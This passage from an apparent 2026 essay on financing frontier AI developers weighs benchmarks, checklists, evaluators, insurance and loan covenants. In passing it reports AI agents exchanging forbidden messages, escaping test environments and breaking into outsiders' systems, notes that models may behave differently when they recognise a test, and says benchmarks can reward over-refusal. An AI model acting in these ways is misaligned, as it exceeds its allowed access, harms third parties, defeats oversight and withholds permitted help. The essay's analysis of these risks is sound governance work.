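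The models in that study are now very old, but more recent work has found related faults. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether each of 571 records of agents at work is unsafe. Its main measure gives no direct credit for recognising that a safe record is safe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

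Another of the four, AgentHarm, scores models on how much of a harmful task they complete. By this measure, the safest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare across three benchmarks was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest. The score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so Llama-3.1-8B may have looked safe because it couldn't complete the tasks. The three benchmarks also ranked the 18 models differently, so a developer could choose the one that makes its model look safest. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and treat their analyses as exploratory.

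AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, even after adjustment for general knowledge, so some safety tests do measure something real. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed tested only a single exchange with a model, whereas the July 2026 agents worked for hours and left one another messages.

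As the "always unsafe" program suggests, a model can score well on safeguards by refusing too much. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, but a model that refused everything would score 100%, so a financier also needs to know how often Astra refuses legitimate requests. That rate would help an investor judge whether the safeguard will last, because the company will be tempted to loosen one that annoys paying customers.

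### When checklists help

Defenders say that checklists raise the minimum standard, and medicine offers good evidence for this. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports on nearly 7,700 patients in eight hospitals around the world. After surgical teams began using a short checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Each item prompted staff to do something useful at that moment, such as confirming the patient's identity.

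Surgical checklists had less effect when their use was required. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals after the province began requiring them to report their checklist use. The hospitals reported very high compliance, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals also started with a much lower death rate than those in the earlier study, so they had less to gain. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals, so other changes may explain part of each result.

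A minimum standard helps most when many companies lack something basic and the required item does some good by itself. Some developers probably do lack basics, since most had no dedicated risk officer when their safety frameworks were graded. But a minimum that consists only of documents can do net harm. Suppose a careful developer from the multitask example spends all 10 units of staff time on safeguards, and a careless one does no safety work at all. A rule requiring two units of documentation from each would cut the careless developer's risk by 0.2 percentage points but raise the careful one's by 0.8, unless the careful developer hired more people. The rule would be worthwhile only if careless developers were more than four times as common as careful ones, or if the documents took little time.

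Another argument for checklists is that they create records courts can use. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The minutes of its board meetings showed no regular discussion of food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed and rejected the argument that complying with food regulations showed that the board had monitored safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so a lender that insisted on dated minutes of safety decisions would help create evidence for a future lawsuit.

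The same kind of record can protect directors who did little. After hackers put malicious code into software made by SolarWinds, shareholders sued, alleging that its full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the board had assigned the subject to committees, whose poor reporting didn't amount to bad faith. Records are therefore most useful when they contain specific facts that someone could later prove false, such as which test runs staff monitored and who approved a release, rather than only showing that a committee exists.

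Financiers can also improve their checklists. In the multitask example, they could award more points for safeguard work. At 2 points a unit instead of 1, the payment at which the developer switches to documentation doubles from $0.4 million to $0.8 million. At 3 points or more, no payment makes it switch. But financiers would have to be able to tell real safeguard work from a document that describes it, and many of them chose a checklist because they couldn't.

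The banking industry's trade bodies revised their principles for sustainability-linked loans in March 2025 to demand more ambitious targets and give firmer guidance on outside review. The studies above mostly cover earlier loans, so they can't show whether the revised principles work. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) think ESG ratings contain some real information but oppose standardising them, because a fixed standard would preserve an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage research into better ones.

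The risk of rewarding paperwork is greater in AI, where a developer may replace its models several times during one loan. A lender could keep the same questions about things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, and let an independent evaluator choose new technical tests each time without telling the developer in advance. In Gujarat, repeat measurements were part of the package that made pollution auditors more honest. An AI lender might have someone pick a few of the developer's answers after the loan closes and ask for the logs behind them. A developer that expected those requests would find it harder to get credit for a safeguard that existed only on paper.

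## Whether financiers need the expertise themselves

A bank needs persistence more than technical skill to ask for the logs behind a developer's answer. Many financiers can't go much further than that on their own, and a sceptic could conclude that it is pointless to expect them to favour safe developers. The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. To favour safe developers, a financier must be able to tell them from careless ones.
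2. A financier can't do this by examining safety practices directly.
3. A financier can't do it by relying on developers' reports or on outside assurers either.

If all three are true, financiers won't favour safer developers. But "can't tell" could mean that financiers judge safety no better than chance, or only that they are often wrong. The evidence so far supports the second reading much better than the first, and a lender can profit from a judgement that is often wrong.

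Marta Khomyn, who lectures in finance at Adelaide University, is similarly pessimistic in CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). She argues that disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that they can do neither with AI. She says about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, so an ordinary saver would find it hard to avoid exposure to AI.

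### Risks that investors already cannot observe

Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant and trustee of a police pension fund, thinks investors don't need to examine AI safeguards themselves. In a 2026 column for Institutional Investor, he points out that asset owners have spent decades pricing risks they can't see. They demand audited statements, covenants and default triggers instead of taking a borrower's word for its accounts. Before they invest in a fund that trades by computer model, they look at how the model would have performed on past data and whether someone can switch it off. He thinks they could treat frontier AI the same way without becoming safety researchers or settling how likely a catastrophe is.

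Calvello has the right method, but his examples have advantages that AI safety lacks. Accountants largely agree on what counts as a debt, and companies default often enough for lenders to learn which warning signs matter. Investors in a trading fund see its returns regularly. Calvello concedes that there is no equivalent of an audited statement for a model's behaviour under stress, and no standard covenant for a system that does something its developers didn't intend. Investors in private funds are in a worse position because they learn only what the manager chooses to tell them, and almost nobody asks managers whether they looked into safety.

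Calvello's objection therefore doesn't refute the premise about direct examination, but it makes that premise less important. Several of his questions are about conduct, such as who outside the company can verify a control, how quickly a fund would learn that one had failed, and whether anyone has ever used their authority to halt a deployment. A trustee can understand the answers to these. Calvello adds that trustees who don't ask may be breaching their duty to beneficiaries. He cites no court ruling to that effect, and for now a trustee could reply that hardly any other fund asks.

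### Reports that non-specialists could compare

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' due diligence could all reward careful developers if everyone worked from the same information. They want developers to publish standard measures that people without AI expertise can use, such as error rates and counts of data breaches. They argue that lower-risk developers would then raise money on better terms and rivals would copy them. They accept that a common format would lose some detail, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

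Standard measures would help a lender who currently cannot compare one developer's "low" risk with another's. But when a measure is easy to compare, developers can easily focus on scoring well and neglect what it leaves out, as the multitask example showed. And if developers had published a standard count of break-ins in June 2026, Anthropic would have reported zero because nobody there had yet found any.

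Tomei and colleagues support their case with BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which cost the company $65 billion and cut its market value by 55%. They credit investors with then pushing BP to disclose more, improve safety and spend $5 billion a year on cleaner energy. However, those investors acted after the disaster, so the case is evidence that investors respond to losses they have already suffered. In 2025, BP sharply cut its spending on cleaner energy while Elliott, an activist shareholder, was pressing it for better returns.

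Tomei and colleagues' other example, Zoom, is more encouraging. When Zoom gained many users during the pandemic, people found weaknesses in its security, and the company hired the specialist firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine it. Tomei and colleagues link this work to improvements including end-to-end encryption. An investor could rely on those firms without understanding cryptography, because specialists broadly agree on what good encryption is.

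### Hiring someone who knows

Banks often finance things they couldn't build. In project finance, lenders are repaid from the income of a single project, such as a power station. They usually appoint an independent engineer, who reviews the design, budget and timetable before the loan, checks progress before each instalment is released, and assesses the final performance tests. The borrower normally pays the fee, but the engineer works for the lenders.

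Some banks also hire experts to assess harm to outsiders. In 2003, ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework for assessing the environmental and social effects of large projects. For the riskiest projects, an independent consultant reviews the borrower's assessment and later monitors the work. The borrower also agrees in the loan contract to follow an environmental and social plan. Consultants judge a project against local law and, in many countries, the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment.

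Hired expertise works best when the field has observable outcomes, settled standards, many similar cases to learn from, and consultants who are liable for their mistakes.

| Condition | Engineer on a power station | Environmental consultant | Evaluator of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standards | Engineering codes, and the output that the contract promises | Many; World Bank guidelines, for example, set a daytime noise limit of 55 decibels near homes | For ordinary computer security, but not for dangerous capabilities |
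| Observable outcomes | The plant produces the promised power or it doesn't | Instruments can measure emissions at once, but harm to a river or a community may take years to appear | Small failures appear within months; a rare catastrophe may not appear until it is too late |
| Many similar cases | Many comparable plants | Many projects, though every site differs | A handful of developers, which replace their models every few months |
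| Liability for mistakes | Usually to the lenders, up to a limit | Sometimes, if the contract provides for it | No announced arrangement gives lenders a claim |

Liability is the easiest of the four to fix, because a lender and an evaluator could agree on it in a contract, even if the evaluator could pay only a small sum. Observable outcomes are harder to supply and probably matter more. Banks have learned which engineers to trust by watching whether plants ran as predicted. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting which AI models will escape their developers' control, so lenders couldn't get that record by paying a higher fee.

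Financiers can hire the expertise to judge security and incident response, but mostly not the expertise to judge the risk that remains once those are in order. A lender could hire a security firm today to check whether a developer's clusters really block outbound traffic, or to try to get out of a test environment. It could also hire someone to stage a false incident and time the response. These jobs come close to meeting all four conditions. Testing whether a model could help design a biological weapon meets almost none of them, and even the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would only partly make up for that.

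### Insurers, who price risk for a living

Insurers should be better than lenders at judging danger, since they lose money directly when they get it wrong. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an ideal in which companies adopt safeguards to get lower premiums, the safeguards become standard practice, and the technology gets safer and cheaper to use. Tomei and colleagues report that something like this happened with commercial buildings, whose owners fitted new roofs after premiums rose in areas prone to disasters. But insurers have seen many storms damage many roofs, and they don't have comparable experience with frontier AI.

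Most insurers that cover AI didn't choose to. More than 90% of the AI risk they carry is "silent", meaning that policies written for other purposes neither include nor exclude it, according to the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Nobody has priced that risk, so a lender can't infer anything about a developer's safety from the fact that it has a policy.

Insurers are starting to remove AI coverage from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley wrote a clause that excludes claims arising from any use or development of AI by anyone. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions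 for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't need expertise in AI safety to use these exclusions, because the exclusions treat careful and careless companies alike.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but the amounts are small. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, one-thirtieth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. OpenAI had arranged about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

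Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Even an insurer with the expertise to understand a model might refuse to cover it for lack of capacity, because one flaw could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers can't afford this kind of loss (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*). So a lender can't assume that a refusal to insure reflects a judgment of the developer's safeguards.

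Insurers that do sell AI cover often test the system with simulations first, which gives outsiders a rough audit. These tests mostly measure how often a product makes errors, which is useful to a company with a customer service chatbot but much less useful for judging whether an agent will break out of a sandbox. Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

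Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, think the insurance industry can catch up. They accept that records of past losses will always lag behind models whose abilities grow this quickly, and suggest setting prices partly by testing the systems, as cyber insurers do with simulated attacks. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. It is a good example of financial firms jointly acquiring expertise that none of them had. But tests of AI models may be less reliable than tests of electric lamps, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

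Some expect that insurers would need help to cover a catastrophe, whether from governments, catastrophe bonds (which pass extreme losses to bond investors) or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurance weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts, such as monitoring customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them, outweigh that effect. Insurers have sometimes failed at this by underpricing risk to win customers or by encouraging them to tick boxes without becoming safer.

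Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes, because ordinary market pressure does least to prevent them. He would have the law require the main developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialised mutual, and would forbid pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. OpenAI has considered a captive, which would spread payments over time, but no outsider would have judged the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up that stands to gain from a mandate, although he says it didn't fund the research. A mutual could draw on its members' engineers, but each member would hesitate to show its security failures to rivals.

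The July break-ins also exposed a gap in insurance. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that the victim's cyber policy may well pay for an attack by an AI agent, but that the developer's own policy won't automatically cover the damage its agent does to others. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley have been reviewing their policy wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). Until insurers settle the wording, a lender might assume that the developer is uninsured and that a large claim would come out of the cash meant for repayment.

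### What telling them apart is worth

A lender also has to ask whether expertise would pay for itself. Suppose a bank considers a one-year loan of $100 million to an AI developer. The bank earns $2 million if the developer repays and loses $60 million if it defaults, because the bank recovers part of the money. Half of applicants are careful and default 1% of the time, while the rest are careless and default 4% of the time.

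- A loan to a careful developer earns 0.99 × $2 million − 0.01 × $60 million = $1.38 million on average.
- A loan to a careless developer earns 0.96 × $2 million − 0.04 × $60 million = −$0.48 million on average.

A bank that can't tell careful developers from careless ones and lends to everyone earns an average of $0.45 million per applicant. A bank that refuses every careless developer earns $1.38 million on half of its applicants and nothing on the rest, an average of $0.69 million per applicant. Perfect judgement is therefore worth $0.24 million per applicant.

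Real judgement will be imperfect. Suppose the bank uses a test that passes 90% of careful developers and a fraction *f* of careless ones. Its average profit per applicant, in millions of dollars, is

0.5 × 0.9 × 1.38 − 0.5 × *f* × 0.48 = 0.621 − 0.24*f*

| Careless developers that pass the test | Profit per applicant | Gain over lending to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $621,000 | $171,000 |
| 20% | $573,000 | $123,000 |
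| 40% | $525,000 | $75,000 |
| 60% | $477,000 | $27,000 |
| 71.25% | $450,000 | Nothing |
| 90% | $405,000 | −$45,000 |

The test can pass more than half of the careless developers and still make the bank money, which weakens the sceptic's case. But if it passes more than 71% of them, the bank would do better without it, because it loses more by refusing good borrowers than it saves by avoiding bad ones. Box-checking raises the share that pass, since careless developers can learn to produce the documents.

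The gain is also small compared with the cost of an audit. A moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so even if it were perfect, at least five banks making loans of this size would have to split the cost to make it worthwhile. If the audit passed 40% of careless developers, it would take 14 banks.

The result depends heavily on how often careless developers default. The bank breaks even on a borrower that defaults about 3.2% of the time. If careless developers defaulted only 3% of the time, the bank would earn $0.14 million on each, so it would lend to everyone. Perfect knowledge of their safety would then be worth something to the bank only if it could charge careless developers more without a rival offering them the old price.

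Caution raises the value of knowing. Tomei and colleagues adjust an investment's value for risk with the formula

RAV = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

where *E*(*X*) is the average return, *σ*(*X*) is the standard deviation (how widely returns vary), and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. With *λ* at 0.1, a loan to a randomly chosen applicant is worth 0.45 − 0.1 × 9.68, or about −$0.52 million, so the bank refuses everybody. A loan to a developer it knows to be careful is worth 1.38 − 0.1 × 6.17, or about $0.76 million. For this bank, being able to recognise careful developers decides whether they get any money at all.

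A bank with hundreds of unrelated loans can ignore much of this variation because good and bad results average out. This may not be true of loans to AI companies, since many of them could default together. Khomyn notes that credit ratings don't account for this risk because they grade each borrower separately.

### Harm that never enters the sum

The bank in this example cares only about default, and careless developers are not necessarily the ones that default. According to Anthropic's prospectus, slower growth could increase its risk of defaulting under its financing agreements, because it owes fixed sums for computing while its revenue depends on customer usage (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). A developer that delays its models for safety may grow more slowly. Suppose a careless market leader has a 1% chance of defaulting and a careful smaller rival has a 4% chance.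 A bank that knew exactly how safe both companies were would lend to the careless one and refuse the careful one.

This is the strongest objection to using expertise to steer money, because it applies even if every premise of the sceptical argument is false. Khomyn argues that safety is a public good, and that each developer bears only a fraction of the cost of a failure but keeps the rewards of moving fast. She concludes that governments must require independent testing before release and make someone clearly liable when an autonomous agent causes harm. Tomei and colleagues concede part of this, since the average return in their formula covers only the investor's own return and leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it.

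Liability would make lenders count some of that harm when they assess a loan, but the law is unsettled. Anthropic told investors that nobody knows whether courts will treat an AI agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and that the limits on liability in its contracts may not hold, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

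Even full liability might not change the bank's decision to lend. Suppose the careless market leader also has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs the public $50 billion, and that the lawsuits would certainly bankrupt it. Its default rate rises from 1% to about 2%, which is still below the 3.2% at which the bank breaks even. The bank expects to earn $0.76 million, so it makes the loan. The accident's expected cost to the public is $500 million a year, but the bank can lose at most $60 million, however large the accident is.

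Banks can choose to consider harms other than default, and the Equator Principles are the main example of lenders using their contracts to protect people outside the deal. The principles have a mixed record. Most of the banks that lent to the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 had adopted them, and they financed it despite the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's fears for its water supply. The version then in force let banks judge a project in the United States by American law. The signatories later tightened the rules, but four of the largest American banks left the association in 2024. A version for frontier AI would face the same pressures, and there would be less agreement about what its rules should require.

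### Questions a non-specialist can check

A financier who wants to favour safer developers can start with questions whose answers leave a record. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests several that insurers could ask any company with AI agents, such as whether a named person is accountable for each system and whether written rules state what it must not do. The table applies the same approach to frontier developers, and its last column estimates what a bank would have learned by asking before July 2026.

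| Question | Record to ask for | Likely answer before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a release, and have they ever done so? | The rule, and dated minutes of each decision | Reassuring. OpenAI could probably have cited its board committee's requests for delay, and Anthropic its limits on the release of Mythos. Neither answer would have covered internal tests, where the break-ins happened. |
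| How soon must the developer tell financiers about an incident? | The clause, and the definition of an incident | No notice of any break-in, because neither company knew of one. A definition that included forbidden messages between agents could have brought a warning from OpenAI in late May. |
| Can outside evaluators publish without permission? | The contract, and any critical report | Partly reassuring. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports in public, but neither company had yet given outsiders employee-level access. |
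| Can staff report dangers safely? | The policy, the number of reports, and how long replies took | Reassuring on paper, since California's law had required protection since January. It would not have exposed break-ins that no employee had noticed. |
| Who last tried to get out of the test environment, and when? | The tester's name, the date and the findings | Probably the most revealing. A tester would almost certainly have found the open internet connection at Anthropic's partner, and might have found the route that OpenAI's agents used. |

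Four of these five questions would have produced mostly comforting answers a few weeks before the break-ins. They cover only what a non-specialist can verify, and the rights and rules on paper can be sound while the technical controls are failing. The questions would still have been worth asking, because a developer with no good answer about who can halt work is probably worse than one with a good answer, and a bank needs only a moderately good test. A bank would also learn a lot if a developer refused to show it the minutes.

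The question about the test environment worked better because its answer is the result of an attempt. A financier needs to know whether the tester got out but doesn't have to understand how. Financiers can ask for the same kind of evidence elsewhere, such as how long staff took to respond to the last drill.

### Covenants that wait for an event

Lenders already use covenants that don't require them to understand the borrower's business. A bond may pay more interest if a rating agency downgrades the company, or let holders demand repayment if someone buys the company. These terms set out in advance what will follow an event, so a lender to an AI developer doesn't have to predict the event or judge the developer's safety on the day it signs.

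| Event | Possible consequence | When it would have applied in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removes a named promise from its safety framework | Lenders may raise the interest rate or stop new lending | On 24 February, when Anthropic's new policy dropped the pledge to pause |
| Agents under test communicate or connect in ways the developer has forbidden | Written notice within five days, with a description of the fix | In late May at OpenAI, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if staff had treated the messages as a breach |
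| A model enters an outsider's systems | An outside investigation that reports to the lenders, and no new lending until it ends | On 20 July at OpenAI, and later that month at Anthropic, for break-ins that began months earlier |
| An insurer cancels or narrows cover for AI | Notice, and a larger cash reserve | Unclear, because neither company has published its policies |

A covenant about forbidden messages might have made the most difference. A legal duty to notify lenders would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to tell someone senior what they saw in late May, although they might have decided the clause didn't apply. The covenant about break-ins would have helped lenders only afterwards. Anthropic's lenders would have heard nothing in May, because a duty to report starts when the developer finds out.

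A penalty for every incident would give developers a reason not to look for them. It might be better to penalize a developer only when an outsider reports a break-in first. OpenAI would have paid under such a clause, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. Anthropic would probably have paid nothing, because it found its break-ins itself, though that took months. The clause would encourage developers to search for break-ins, but a developer could also avoid the penalty because its victims didn't notice one.

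A clause like this could also lead developers to sort themselves by the loan they choose, so a financier might not need to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of triggering the clause during the loan and a careless one has a 30% chance. The bank offers a $100 million loan with or without the clause. Without it, the loan costs $2.5 million in interest, which is just enough for the bank to break even on a careless developer. With it, the loan costs $1.7 million in interest, plus a $4 million fee if an outsider finds a break-in before the developer does.

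| Developer | Expected cost of the plain loan | Expected cost of the loan with the clause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $2.5 million | $1.7 million + 5% of $4 million = $1.9 million | The clause |
| Careless | $2.5 million | $1.7 million + 30% of $4 million = $2.9 million | The plain loan |

The careful developer pays less than the original $2 million and the careless one pays more. Without knowing anything about AI, the bank earns about $0.64 million per applicant, close to the $0.69 million it would earn with perfect judgement. Economists call this screening, and insurers use it when they offer a lower premium to drivers who accept a larger deductible.

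This depends on developers knowing which kind they are. In May 2026 Anthropic would presumably have accepted the clause in good faith, and so might a developer with far worse monitoring. Overconfident developers would choose the cheaper loan and the bank would gain less, though it would later collect the fee from some of them.

Lenders also have to be willing to use their rights. Demanding early repayment after a break-in could bankrupt the developer and cost the lenders money, so they would be tempted to waive the breach of the loan terms. A higher interest rate or a freeze on new lending is a more believable threat.

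A developer can also refuse the covenants and borrow elsewhere. The Equator Principles gained influence partly because a company building a dam usually needs several large banks, and many of those banks had signed. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from its public offering in November, according to Hindustan Times, and can turn down a lender much more easily than a dam builder can.
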